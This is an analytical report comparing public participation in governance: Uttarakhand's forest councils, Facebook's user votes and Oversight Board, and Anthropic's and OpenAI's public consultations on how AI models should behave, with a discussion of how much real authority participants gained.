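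These details come from *Undoing missed forest reforms*, an opinion article in The Pioneer by the former head of the forest department's van panchayat wing, who worked on the reforms. Mishra's article and Down To Earth's *A step back by Uttarakhand* give the same two numbers, but the numbers may well come from a single source. The former official is well informed but has an obvious interest in defending his work. He wants the forest department to take over the councils' elections, so his preferred reforms would not simply move power from officials to villagers.

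The government confirmed that it had changed the rules and promised to make the councils more powerful and self-reliant, according to ThePrint's *Uttarakhand cabinet approves Forest Panchayat Amendment rules*. The government also called this the first change to the British-era laws, which is wrong because governments had already revised the councils' rules several times.

According to the former official, the amendments centralised routine administrative and financial decisions. They also extended the term of forest management plans from five years to ten, so a village with a bad plan may have to wait longer to replace it.

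In June 2024, after a season of severe fires, the state also gave the councils' elected heads the status of designated forest officers (Sethi 2024, *Van panchayats can take steps to check forest fires*). This status might help with enforcement, which had always been a weakness, but it strengthens the heads' position more clearly than the villagers' control over the rules.

### Power within the councils

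Even without interference, a council can represent its village poorly. In Ghargaon, a husband and wife had shared the position of head for three terms. One council member told IndiaSpend that he didn't attend meetings and didn't know what had happened to the money the village received in 2020 for planting trees and building small dams. This looks like elite capture, which is also a risk when fishers share in management.

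Some of the exclusion is customary. Rights in a council forest normally pass from father to sons, according to a case study published by FAO, so daughters have none even if they stay in the village. The council of Sarmoli-Jainti used its authority to correct this injustice by recognising the rights of all women who live there permanently, but other councils are free to leave it in place.

Refusing joint management with the state does not guarantee good management either. The village assembly in Makku refused it, and its council has an elaborate system of policing and taxation. Yet India Water Portal's *Women's leadership in van panchayats* reports that illegal felling continues and few saplings survive in the forest, which 77 other villages also use. Nearby, women from Kail took over degraded land beside their fields in the 1980s, patrolled it regularly, and could eventually collect fodder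 and fuel there.

The state is only partly to blame for these problems. People have also moved away from the hills, and some young people have little interest in the councils. A 25-year-old in Ghargaon told IndiaSpend that he didn't know what his council was for. Still, official neglect can make elite capture worse. Chandan Singh Bisht, who headed the council in Meora, served 13 years instead of the intended ten because the revenue department didn't hold elections on time.

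The department's officials see their role differently. T.R. Bijulal, a forest officer, told IndiaSpend that the councils are independent and that his department allocates their budgets, monitors their spending, and helps them work. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a council may be legally independent but able to do very little without the department's money.

### Warning signs

Several changes in Uttarakhand could have alerted villagers that they were losing power even though they still formally participated. Each change might have an innocent explanation, but together they are hard to dismiss.

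- Officials start to describe decision-makers as recipients. The joint-management agreement called villagers beneficiaries, although many of them had been running their forests for decades.
- The stronger party has to approve ordinary spending. A committee that needs a forest guard's cooperation to use its bank account will find it difficult to oppose the forest department.
- Fixed limits lose their value. The ceilings on councils' routine transactions have not changed since 2000, according to The Pioneer, so inflation reduces what they can do every year without anyone having to amend a rule. A public panel on AI could lose ground in the same way if its budget stayed fixed while the number of models grew.
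- Elections lapse. Before the reforms of 2020–22, compliance with the election requirements was only 6%. It then rose to 69%, which suggests that the earlier failure was mostly a matter of official effort.
- Public records disappear. The Pioneer reports that the forest department's websites no longer carry the corrected land records or the system for monitoring the reforms.
- A long consultation ends in a different decision, and nobody has to justify the difference. The state could set aside three years of work on the 2023 draft because the consultation had never bound it to anything.
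- Stronger rights exist in law but never reach anyone. India's Forest Rights Act of 2006 lets communities claim the right to manage forests. By 2019 people in Uttarakhand had filed more than 3,000 community claims, and the state had not granted one, according to a report that IndiaSpend cites.

Uttarakhand had 6,777 forest councils in 2001 and more than 11,000 by the 2020s, although IndiaSpend found that only about half of them were active. Anyone who measured participation by counting them would have thought it was flourishing and missed the councils' loss of authority.

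## Meta's user votes and its Oversight Board

The communities in the fisheries and forests mostly got their authority from a government or a court. Facebook, the company now called Meta, has instead twice limited its own power. Between 2009 and 2012 it let users vote on the documents that governed the site, then abolished the voting, although most people who voted wanted to keep it. Since 2020 it has let a group of outside experts, the Oversight Board, overrule it on individual posts, but it has promised to fund the Board only through 2028.

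### Three votes under a 30% rule

In February 2009, new terms of service set off protests over who controlled the information that people shared on Facebook. The company withdrew the terms and offered users a vote on their replacement. Facebook (2009) promised to treat the result as binding if more than 30% of active users took part. Later changes would also go to a vote if 7,000 people commented on them. New products had to comply with the governing documents, but users had no vote on whether or when Facebook launched them.

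| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Keep the old terms of use, or adopt new principles and a statement of rights | Keep the existing terms and data policy, or adopt revised ones | Keep the existing terms and data policy, or adopt revised ones that ended voting |
| Users | 200 million | More than 900 million | More than 1 billion |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | 60 million | 270 million | 300 million |
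| Votes cast | More than 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Result | 74% for the new documents | 87% for the old ones | 88% for the old ones |
| What Facebook did | Adopted the new documents | Adopted the new documents | Adopted the new documents |

In the first vote, users backed Facebook's new documents, so the company could adopt them without overruling the voters. But turnout was only about a hundredth of what the rule required, Ortutay (2009) reported in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*, and the company's general counsel said it would consider lowering the threshold. Three years later the threshold was still 30%. Elliot Schrage (2012), Facebook's head of communications and public policy, acknowledged in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the process had not changed since 2009.

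eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that the site's growth had made votes too easy to trigger and harder to make binding. By December 2012, a binding result required about 300 million votes, roughly 450 times the number cast. The 7,000 comments needed to trigger a vote had gone from the equivalent of one user in 29,000 to one in 143,000.

### How the last vote ended voting

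In November 2012, *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (Schrage, 2012) proposed ending the votes and keeping only the comment period. Schrage argued that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. *Facebook proposes to end voting on privacy issues* (Ortutay, 2012) reported that many users left only a word or two of objection.

Facebook had also become a listed company since 2009, and a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission now required regular audits of its privacy practices. Schrage had described regulators as a new layer of accountability. This is reasonable, because a regulator has powers over a company that its users lack. But regulators enforce the law, and a privacy policy change can be legal and still unwelcome.

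The proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, The Daily Dot reported, which triggered a vote under the rule Facebook wanted to abolish. The privacy group EPIC urged the company to withdraw the plan. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing documents and, with them, the right to vote. Because turnout was far below 30%, Facebook treated the result as advice. It adopted the new documents the day after voting closed, as Schrage (2012) announced in *Our Site Governance Vote*.

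Facebook made some changes in response to comments, such as clearer language on sharing information with its affiliates. So users had some influence as advisers, but none of the three votes stopped anything the company had proposed.

### What turnout rule would have worked

Lowering the turnout threshold would not have been enough. Even at 1%, none of the three votes would have been binding. A threshold of about 0.03% would have made all three binding, but it would have let some 300,000 people decide for a billion in December 2012, and a determined campaign could probably find that many.

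The bigger problem was that Facebook's changes went ahead when turnout fell short, so not voting had the same effect as voting for them. A turnout requirement in a referendum usually protects existing law from a small, motivated minority, but Facebook's protected the company's proposals from its users. If low turnout had left the old documents in force, Facebook would have had a strong reason to encourage people to vote, or to set a threshold they could reach. But low turnout could then have blocked changes that most users would have accepted, like those of 2009, or that a regulator had demanded.

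A random sample would probably have worked better than either rule. Facebook could have invited 10,000 users chosen by lottery, paid them for their time, and kept the old documents until they decided. If 30% had taken part, the margin of sampling error for those 3,000 people would have been about 2 percentage points, so chance alone could not explain a majority of 88%. The people who accepted might still differ from those who ignored the invitation, and a lottery would give few places to a small group that bore most of the harm.

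### Indifference or poor design

There is good evidence that most users didn't care. In 2009 Facebook promoted the vote with 60 million ad impressions and a video of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS* (2009). Julius Harper, who helped lead the protests, still complained that many people hadn't known about it. He may have been right, since 60 million impressions is fewer than one for every three users. But lack of notice doesn't explain the low turnout in the last vote. Facebook emailed more than a billion people about it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*, and fewer than one in a thousand voted.

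The design also discouraged people who did care. Voters in 2009 had to compare two sets of lengthy policy documents, and the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) attributed much of the result to this. In 2012 they had to accept or reject a whole package, so someone who liked the new message settings but wanted to keep the votes could not choose both. One user quoted in WGBH's *Yet Another Shift in Facebook Policies Raises Privacy Concerns* (2012) said there were too many complex issues and not enough time to understand them. Anyone who had read the rules also knew that the vote would almost certainly not count.

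Most people probably didn't care how Facebook's terms were worded. The turnout doesn't show that they would have ignored a short question whose answer bound the company, because Facebook never asked one. Most people's indifference is also not a good reason to overrule the few who take an interest, particularly when seven out of eight of them object.

In April 2009 a group of researchers called the process "democracy theatre", according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. That seems harsh for the first vote, when Facebook had no earlier turnout to learn from. By 2012 it knew that a 30% turnout was unrealistic but kept the threshold, which made the votes tokenism whether or not anyone at Facebook intended it.

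### The Oversight Board's charter, trust and members

Zuckerberg first suggested a body "almost like a Supreme Court" for Facebook in April 2018. The company published the Oversight Board's charter in September 2019, and the Board selected its first cases in October 2020. The Board now covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Facebook wanted the Board to be independent but also had to pay for it, so it set up a noncharitable purpose trust under Delaware law, as Thomas, Duda and Maurer (2019) explain in *Independence With a Purpose*. Most trusts hold property for particular people, but this kind serves a stated purpose. Meta pays money into the trust, which manages the funds. The trust and a company it owns oversee the Board's operations and hold the members' contracts. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling.

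Facebook chose a small group of initial members, who then helped select others. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) specified that the Board would lead later selections and the trust would formally appoint the members. Anyone could suggest a candidate. Members may serve up to three terms of three years each. Facebook originally planned for as many as 40 members, but the Board has 21.

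### How a case reaches the Board

Someone who disagrees with Meta's decision to remove a post, or to leave one up, must first exhaust the company's own appeals process. They can then appeal to the Board, and Meta can also refer cases itself. An early guide by the Oversight Board gives the steps:

1. The user or the company brings the case within 15 days of Meta's final decision.
2. A committee of Board members selects the cases to hear.
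3. The Board publishes a description and takes public comments for two weeks.
4. A panel of five members decides the case and presents its decision to the Board for ratification.
5. The Board publishes the decision within 90 days of Meta's final decision, and Meta carries it out.

The Board can decide urgent cases within 30 days of accepting them. Members examine whether Meta followed its own policies, its stated values and its human rights commitments. They use international human rights law partly because Meta can't rewrite it.

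The Board therefore has considerable control over its agenda, at least for posts, and can take up cases that Meta would rather it not review. But it can hear only a tiny share of complaints. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules. The Board has issued a little over 200 decisions in more than five years.

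### Binding on posts, advisory on policy

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. When the Board recommends a change to the rules, Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but may reject the change. The same applies to policy advisory opinions, which the Board writes when Meta asks for guidance on a broader question.

The difference comes from the charter, in which Facebook promised to obey the rulings on content but only to consider the advice on policy. The first promise was presumably easier to make because restoring one post takes little effort, while a policy change can affect billions of people and the company's revenue. A ruling can reach further if the Board asks Meta to apply it to identical posts, but Meta does so only as far as this is "technically and operationally feasible", and Meta seems to decide what is feasible. Axios'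 *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019) reported that the company would weigh whether to apply judgments more widely.

Ovadya and colleagues place the Board's rulings on posts at L4 of their Democracy Levels, because Meta has committed in advance to a regular stream of binding decisions. They place its policy opinions at L1, where a body only informs a decision that someone else makes. The Board therefore has more power over individual posts than over policy, which is the larger matter. Facebook's old votes were arguably also at L4 on paper, since 7,000 comments triggered a vote automatically, but the turnout rule kept them at L1 in practice.

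Meta has apparently kept its promise on posts. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years, the company has honoured the Board's rulings and answered its recommendations. But the Board's published powers include nothing like the right of Washington's tribes to ask a federal judge to enforce an agreement against the state. If Meta stopped complying, the Board would presumably have to rely on publicity.

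### How much of the advice Meta takes

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) count more than 300 recommendations and estimate that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them in whole or in part. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

The 75% figure should be read with care. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a similar figure, 74% of 317 recommendations, but that includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. Recommendations to do what a company already does are the easiest to adopt. A percentage also counts a minor change to a notification the same as a change to the rules on political speech.

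But some of the advice clearly had large effects. Meta used to remove posts that placed the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", near the name of a person or group it considered dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other single word. After Meta adopted most of the Board's recommendations on it, widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. Meta also started telling users which rule they had broken and introduced labels for AI-generated images and videos. Two hundred rulings on single posts could hardly have achieved as much, so the Board's advice may have done more for users than its binding power. But Meta may also take the advice more seriously because it must answer the Board's questions in binding cases.

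Even when Meta adopts the Board's advice, the problem can persist. In 2023 the Board urged Meta to develop a framework for protecting elections, and in June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had done so. In October 2026 the Board criticised Meta for recurring failures during elections, including action against an Instagram account of the American protest movement No Kings and against advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the Board also asked why the accounts were not in the programme that gives prominent users extra human review. The Board had made 32 recommendations about that programme.

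### The policy change of January 2025

In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender and end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The new rules allowed users to call gay people mentally ill or refer to women as household property. Meta also stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. Zuckerberg said the old system had produced too many mistakes and "too much censorship", but The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) noted that Meta gave no data on error rates.

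Zuckerberg may have been right that Meta removed too many posts, since the Board itself had often overturned removals. But the Board could not delay or block the overhaul, a change that affected far more posts than all its rulings combined. Its members could only respond afterwards, and in April 2025 they publicly criticised the company and made 17 recommendations, including better enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment.

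Later that year Meta did ask for the Board's advice on expanding Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, beyond the United States. This gave the Board a chance to influence the expansion, but Meta chose when to ask and could ignore the advice.

### Money and AI in 2026

Meta's ability to end the arrangement became more obvious in April 2026, when Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Meta had also been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. In 2024 it had committed to fund the Board with at least $30 million a year for three years.

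In May, Meta agreed to add enough money to keep the Board running through 2028, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. The Board didn't disclose the amount, but Platformer put it at $13 million, according to TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026).

An irrevocable trust protects the money Meta has already given, so the company can't withdraw it to punish the Board for an unfavorable ruling. But the trust doesn't oblige Meta to give more. Board members know that their institution will probably close, or have to find other work, if Meta loses interest. Most of the fisheries arrangements that ended did so for much the same reason. There is no clear evidence that dependence on Meta has softened the Board's decisions, and its criticism in October 2026 was not timid.

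The Board's powers grew in 2026, when it began to review Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts. Its first such case raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

The Oversight Board has also ruled on several posts made with AI. Its *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. In another case, the Board ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman. These rulings bind Meta as a publisher of other people's posts, but they give the Board no authority over how Meta trains its own AI models or what those models output.

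Board members want to work with AI companies, and they have published a report on whether language models stifle political speech. Working with AI companies would require changes to the Board's legal documents, and Meta has not moved forward with them, according to Quartz (2026). Meta can therefore prevent the Board from overseeing other companies.

Individual members can still criticise other developers. Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, objects that Anthropic's constitution gives users no rights, no appeals and no independent review. She wants these protections to cover everyone the model may affect, although she concedes that the Oversight Board's own powers are "sharply limited". An appeals body would be harder to design for a chatbot. A disputed post is public and stays the same while the Board considers it, whereas a chatbot may give a different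 answer each time, and the person harmed by an answer may never see it.

### An unelected board

One of the Board's founding members defended it in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The author concedes that Meta chose many of the first members, including the author, and is still the only funder, and that the Board has too many lawyers and too few people from outside North America and Europe. But the author argues that members use their independence and that binding rulings have made Meta correct its decisions. For example, after the Board overruled it, Meta restored a video it had taken down in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. The author wants AI companies to create similar bodies, but with members the company doesn't choose and more than one funder.

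Ovadya and colleagues observe that Meta did not design the Board to be democratically representative. Users can appeal and submit comments, and the Board has received more than 11,000 comments, but nobody outside the Board and its trust can vote a member in or out. Better geographical balance among members would bring more knowledge to the Board but would not give outsiders a vote on who serves.

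How much it matters whether the Board represents the public depends on what it is deciding. Few people expect judges to mirror the population when they apply an existing rule to one case. Independence is more useful for that task, and an elected board might be quicker to rule against unpopular speakers. But courts usually apply laws that elected legislatures have passed, whereas the Board applies rules that Meta wrote and human rights standards that leave its members considerable room for interpretation.

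The objection is much stronger for policy. If Meta made every Board recommendation binding, 21 people who choose their own successors would set the limits of speech for billions. Meta would have less power, but its users and others affected by its platforms would have no more than now. Meta also runs Community Forums, which it intends to be representative, but these only inform its decisions, so Ovadya and colleagues place them at L1 as well.

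## Public consultations on model specifications at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how AI models should behave. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers in 2023, and OpenAI revised parts of its Model Spec in 2025. Both companies published their methods and much of their data, so outsiders can trace most of the process that turned the answers into rules. The organisers made choices at nearly every step, and the participants could not reverse any of them.

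### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic ran its experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project. Huang, Liao and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that they recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because they relied on a survey company's demographic data. They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter had data problems. The filter was practical, but it excluded people whom AI can affect even if they know nothing about it.

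Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers cut the statements to 275 by removing any that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant. Deciding what was irrelevant took more judgement than the other removals. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution would not enable the model to report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but AI agents can now send emails, so they could report a crime. Participants could not contest such decisions, then or later.

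To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software had sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the score for each statement was:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.72. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.723, so this one would just miss. A statement with unanimous support in one group and 60% in the other would score only 0.6, even if the first group was much larger.

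*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. The consensus score partly answers this objection, because a large group could not simply outvote a small one. But the software grouped participants by their overall voting patterns, not by how much a rule affected them. If deaf participants voted like everyone else on most statements, the software would have spread them across the two groups, and their objections to a rule about captions would hardly have changed its score.

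The organisers, not the participants, also set the cut-off score of 0.723. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted texts of similar length so that training would be more likely to work and the models would be easier to compare. More than half of the 275 statements scored below the cut-off.

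The organisers then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Three people merged the statements separately and settled their differences by consensus. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these choices affected how well the principles represented the public. They do not describe participants approving the finished text.

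### The model trained on the public's rules

In Constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic used, a model compares two responses and chooses the one that better fits a written principle. Those choices guide further training. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, and kept everything else the same, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

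About half the ideas in the two texts overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and helping people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

The public model did about as well as the standard one on tests of language and mathematics. It also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when it has too little information to answer a question. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

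Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The standard model scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, a difference that was only just statistically significant. On the usual interpretation of such scores, it would win about 53% of direct comparisons. (The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place, so even the direction of this small difference is not entirely clear.)

The public model's political opinions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. People may not want a chatbot to share their politics, so a model can follow the public's rules without reflecting the public's political opinions.

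These results are good evidence that ordinary people can produce rules that a company can train on without making the model less capable. They are weaker evidence that public authorship reduces bias, because the two constitutions differed in many ways. The positive wording might have mattered as much as the values. Huang and colleagues tested only one public constitution, and they had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules.

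Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used only one clause from the public's constitution to train a deployed model. The experiment was meant to test a method, so Anthropic broke no promise by leaving out the rest.

### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 survey

OpenAI began in 2023 with its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, notes that the teams had trouble with shifting public opinion, biased selection of participants, and combining views on polarising issues. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

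OpenAI later ran its own studies. In February 2025, it said that pilots with around 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications" to the Model Spec, but that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives. It published a fuller account that August in *Collective alignment* (2025).

This survey covered just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their views in their own language. They each reviewed between five and 20 prompts instead of reading the Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, gave their reasons, and rated criteria for a good answer. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and used models to write answers that reflected different opinions.

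Asking people about particular answers can reveal disagreements that general principles hide. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation among their participants, but people can easily agree that an AI should be respectful and then disagree about what respect requires. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of a large collection of people's preferences about chatbots, argues that the search for a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus". Keeping only the most widely accepted principles tends to leave out the disputes in which it matters most who decides.

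To find out whether the participants agreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec's rules. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Participants never saw the Spec, so the 80% agreement does not show that they approved of it. The figure may also be less impressive than it sounds, because chance alone would produce 50% agreement if OpenAI counted pairs of answers, as it did in a later study. The model had also learned from human preference data before it ranked anything, so part of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says that another model might interpret the same rules differently.

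### Which changes OpenAI made

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some preferences that the automated method missed, such as that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

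OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, considering public preferences alongside safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits on deployment. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, which is understandable because the highest rules include those against helping someone build a weapon. But users can already change many of the lower rules themselves, so public input was least likely to change the rules that users cannot.

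OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise the main decisions. They are secondary sources, but the later text of the Spec is consistent with them.

| Subject | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted clearer wording that allows it whatever the topic, politician or party | The change clarified an existing rule |
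| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused, although many participants wanted more of it | Risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, although a large share of participants supported it | Need for more research and safeguards |

In its release notes for 12 September 2025, OpenAI also credited the process with several improvements to the sections on safety limits and on seeking the truth. This went further than Anthropic's experiment because OpenAI changed the document it uses. Still, in the three cases in the table, participants got a clearer version of an existing rule but not the two changes that would have altered OpenAI's policy.

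OpenAI may well have been right to reject what participants wanted on tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to every voter. Those voters would also be part of the affected public, so a company can sometimes protect affected people by rejecting a survey panel's preferences.

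But OpenAI could have explained the risk to the participants and asked them again. Many might have changed their minds, and if they hadn't, the company would have known that they disagreed with its judgement and hadn't just overlooked the risk. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledges that it may have misread their intentions. It did at least give reasons, unlike Uttarakhand's government when it set aside most of the draft rules for the forest councils.

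The 27 October version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) kept both restrictions. The model could write a speech for a candidate but not a letter that played on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It still could not write erotica outside contexts such as science, history or art. OpenAI said it was exploring how to allow more. It also said that many users had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first Spec came out in May 2024, so the survey confirmed a demand that OpenAI already knew about.

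### What followed in 2026

The closest thing to a new round in 2026 was a follow-up to the same survey. In January, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria that the original participants had rated or written for 986 prompts. Each criterion had a score from −10 to 10 showing how strongly people wanted a model to follow or avoid it.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with no more than four compatible criteria for most prompts. In the full version, a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal had one criterion against adding religious commentary and another in favour of explaining the Islamic context. The shorter version omits both. It is easier to use, but they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

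They then asked 982 people, 297 of them new, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of the individual comparisons and placed higher in the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore predict what a group will prefer on average better than what any one person will prefer.

This work could help outsiders measure the gap between what people want and what a model does, but it did not give the participants any more power. Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as the participants' views, not OpenAI's. The study tested the criteria and gave participants no amendments to the Spec to approve.

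In March, OpenAI said it was investing in collective alignment and other ways of gathering public feedback. It mentioned no new survey in its release notes for the August 2026 Spec revision. In October, it asked for comments only after publishing the reorganised Spec.

### Why both exercises were advisory

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public in very different ways, but they kept similar decisions for themselves. Anthropic made some of these decisions with the Collective Intelligence Project.

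| Step | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | Americans familiar with generative AI | English readers in 19 countries |
| Setting the question | Supplied 21 opening statements | Selected the prompts and generated the answers |
| Sorting the responses | Cut 1,127 statements to 275 | Concentrated on the largest gaps between participants and the Spec |
| Drafting the rules | Merged and reworded statements | Turned disagreements into proposed amendments |
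| Deciding what to keep | Stopped at 95 ideas | Put the proposals through internal review |
| Using the result | Trained a research model on the full text and a deployed model on one clause | Adopted some changes and deferred or refused others |

Someone has to make most of these choices in any consultation, and even a legislature has clerks who merge amendments and tidy their wording. The first five steps would be compatible with binding authority if the participants could approve the result or an independent body ran the process. The last step is different because it lets the company drop the finished rules, even if it had no influence over how people wrote them.

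Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment at L1 of their Democracy Levels, where the public only informs a decision. OpenAI's survey also belongs at L1. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic's process could have reached L2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would merge, transform, and accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had made a binding commitment to adopt them.

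The public's rules had nearly full effect on Anthropic's research model, because the organisers trained it on the whole constitution. But this gave the public power over a model built for an experiment, and a company can easily accept the public's decision about a product it does not plan to sell.

Better discussion would not have given participants more authority over Anthropic's or OpenAI's decisions. Meta's Community Forums gave people more chance to learn from one another than either company's exercises did. According to Landemore, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups for Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people, on generative AI. Topics included how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Hearing other views may help people give better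 advice, but Meta still decided what to do with it.

### The charge of participation-washing

Critics use the term participation-washing for consultations that make a company's decisions look more democratic than they are. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) raises the underlying problem that people provide input but have no power over the model's final configuration. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

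That conclusion is slightly too harsh on OpenAI, which did amend the Spec. Whether a consultation is tokenism also depends on how the company describes it. OpenAI said that it had rejected some proposals and that changes went through internal review, so readers would not think the participants had decided. This is advisory input, and calling it tokenism would be unfair. But OpenAI opens the same account by stating that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The consultation does not live up to that principle, because OpenAI still approves the final text by itself.

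Huang and colleagues avoided claiming that their participants spoke for the American public, and they warned that their method might distract people from the need for public input into how companies are governed. They also wrote that the public had "directed the behavior of a language model". This was true of the experimental model but could easily mislead readers about Claude.

Ovadya and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism by arguing that organisations need practice. A company that has never consulted anyone could do a lot of damage by binding itself to a badly designed process, so it makes sense to compare early trials with what companies did before, rather than with an ideal. Researchers have learned a good deal from the trials. Anthropic's showed how to turn votes into training instructions, and OpenAI's linked public preferences to specific clauses of a specification the company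 was using.

If practice were leading towards shared power, though, the companies should by now be giving up some control. Anthropic wrote its new constitution three years after its experiment, without a comparable public process. OpenAI progressed from grants to a survey that changed the Spec, but both were at L1. The trials could go on indefinitely unless a company announces which decisions it would hand over once the methods were good enough, and how it would judge that. Such an announcement would make the argument from practice much more convincing.

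Another reply is that public input can make a model better, as the lower bias scores in Anthropic's experiment suggest. This is a good reason to consult people even if they have no final say, but it does not justify leaving the final say with the company. If anything, the result weakens a common argument against binding authority, that ordinary people would write rules that ruin the product. A company that accepts the evidence would need some other reason for using only one clause.

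### Landemore's plan for a global consultation

Landemore's proposal of August 2026 relies on a further reply, that a public text can influence companies and governments without any legal force. She wants Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others to help people around the world write a constitution for AI, in three stages:

1. Chatbots ask people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. The companies' models combine the answers into a draft within months and show where regions disagree.
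2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the models' reasoning.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global citizens' assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

She would prefer to begin with in-person assemblies but thinks AI may advance too quickly for that. If time runs out, the world would at least have the first draft.

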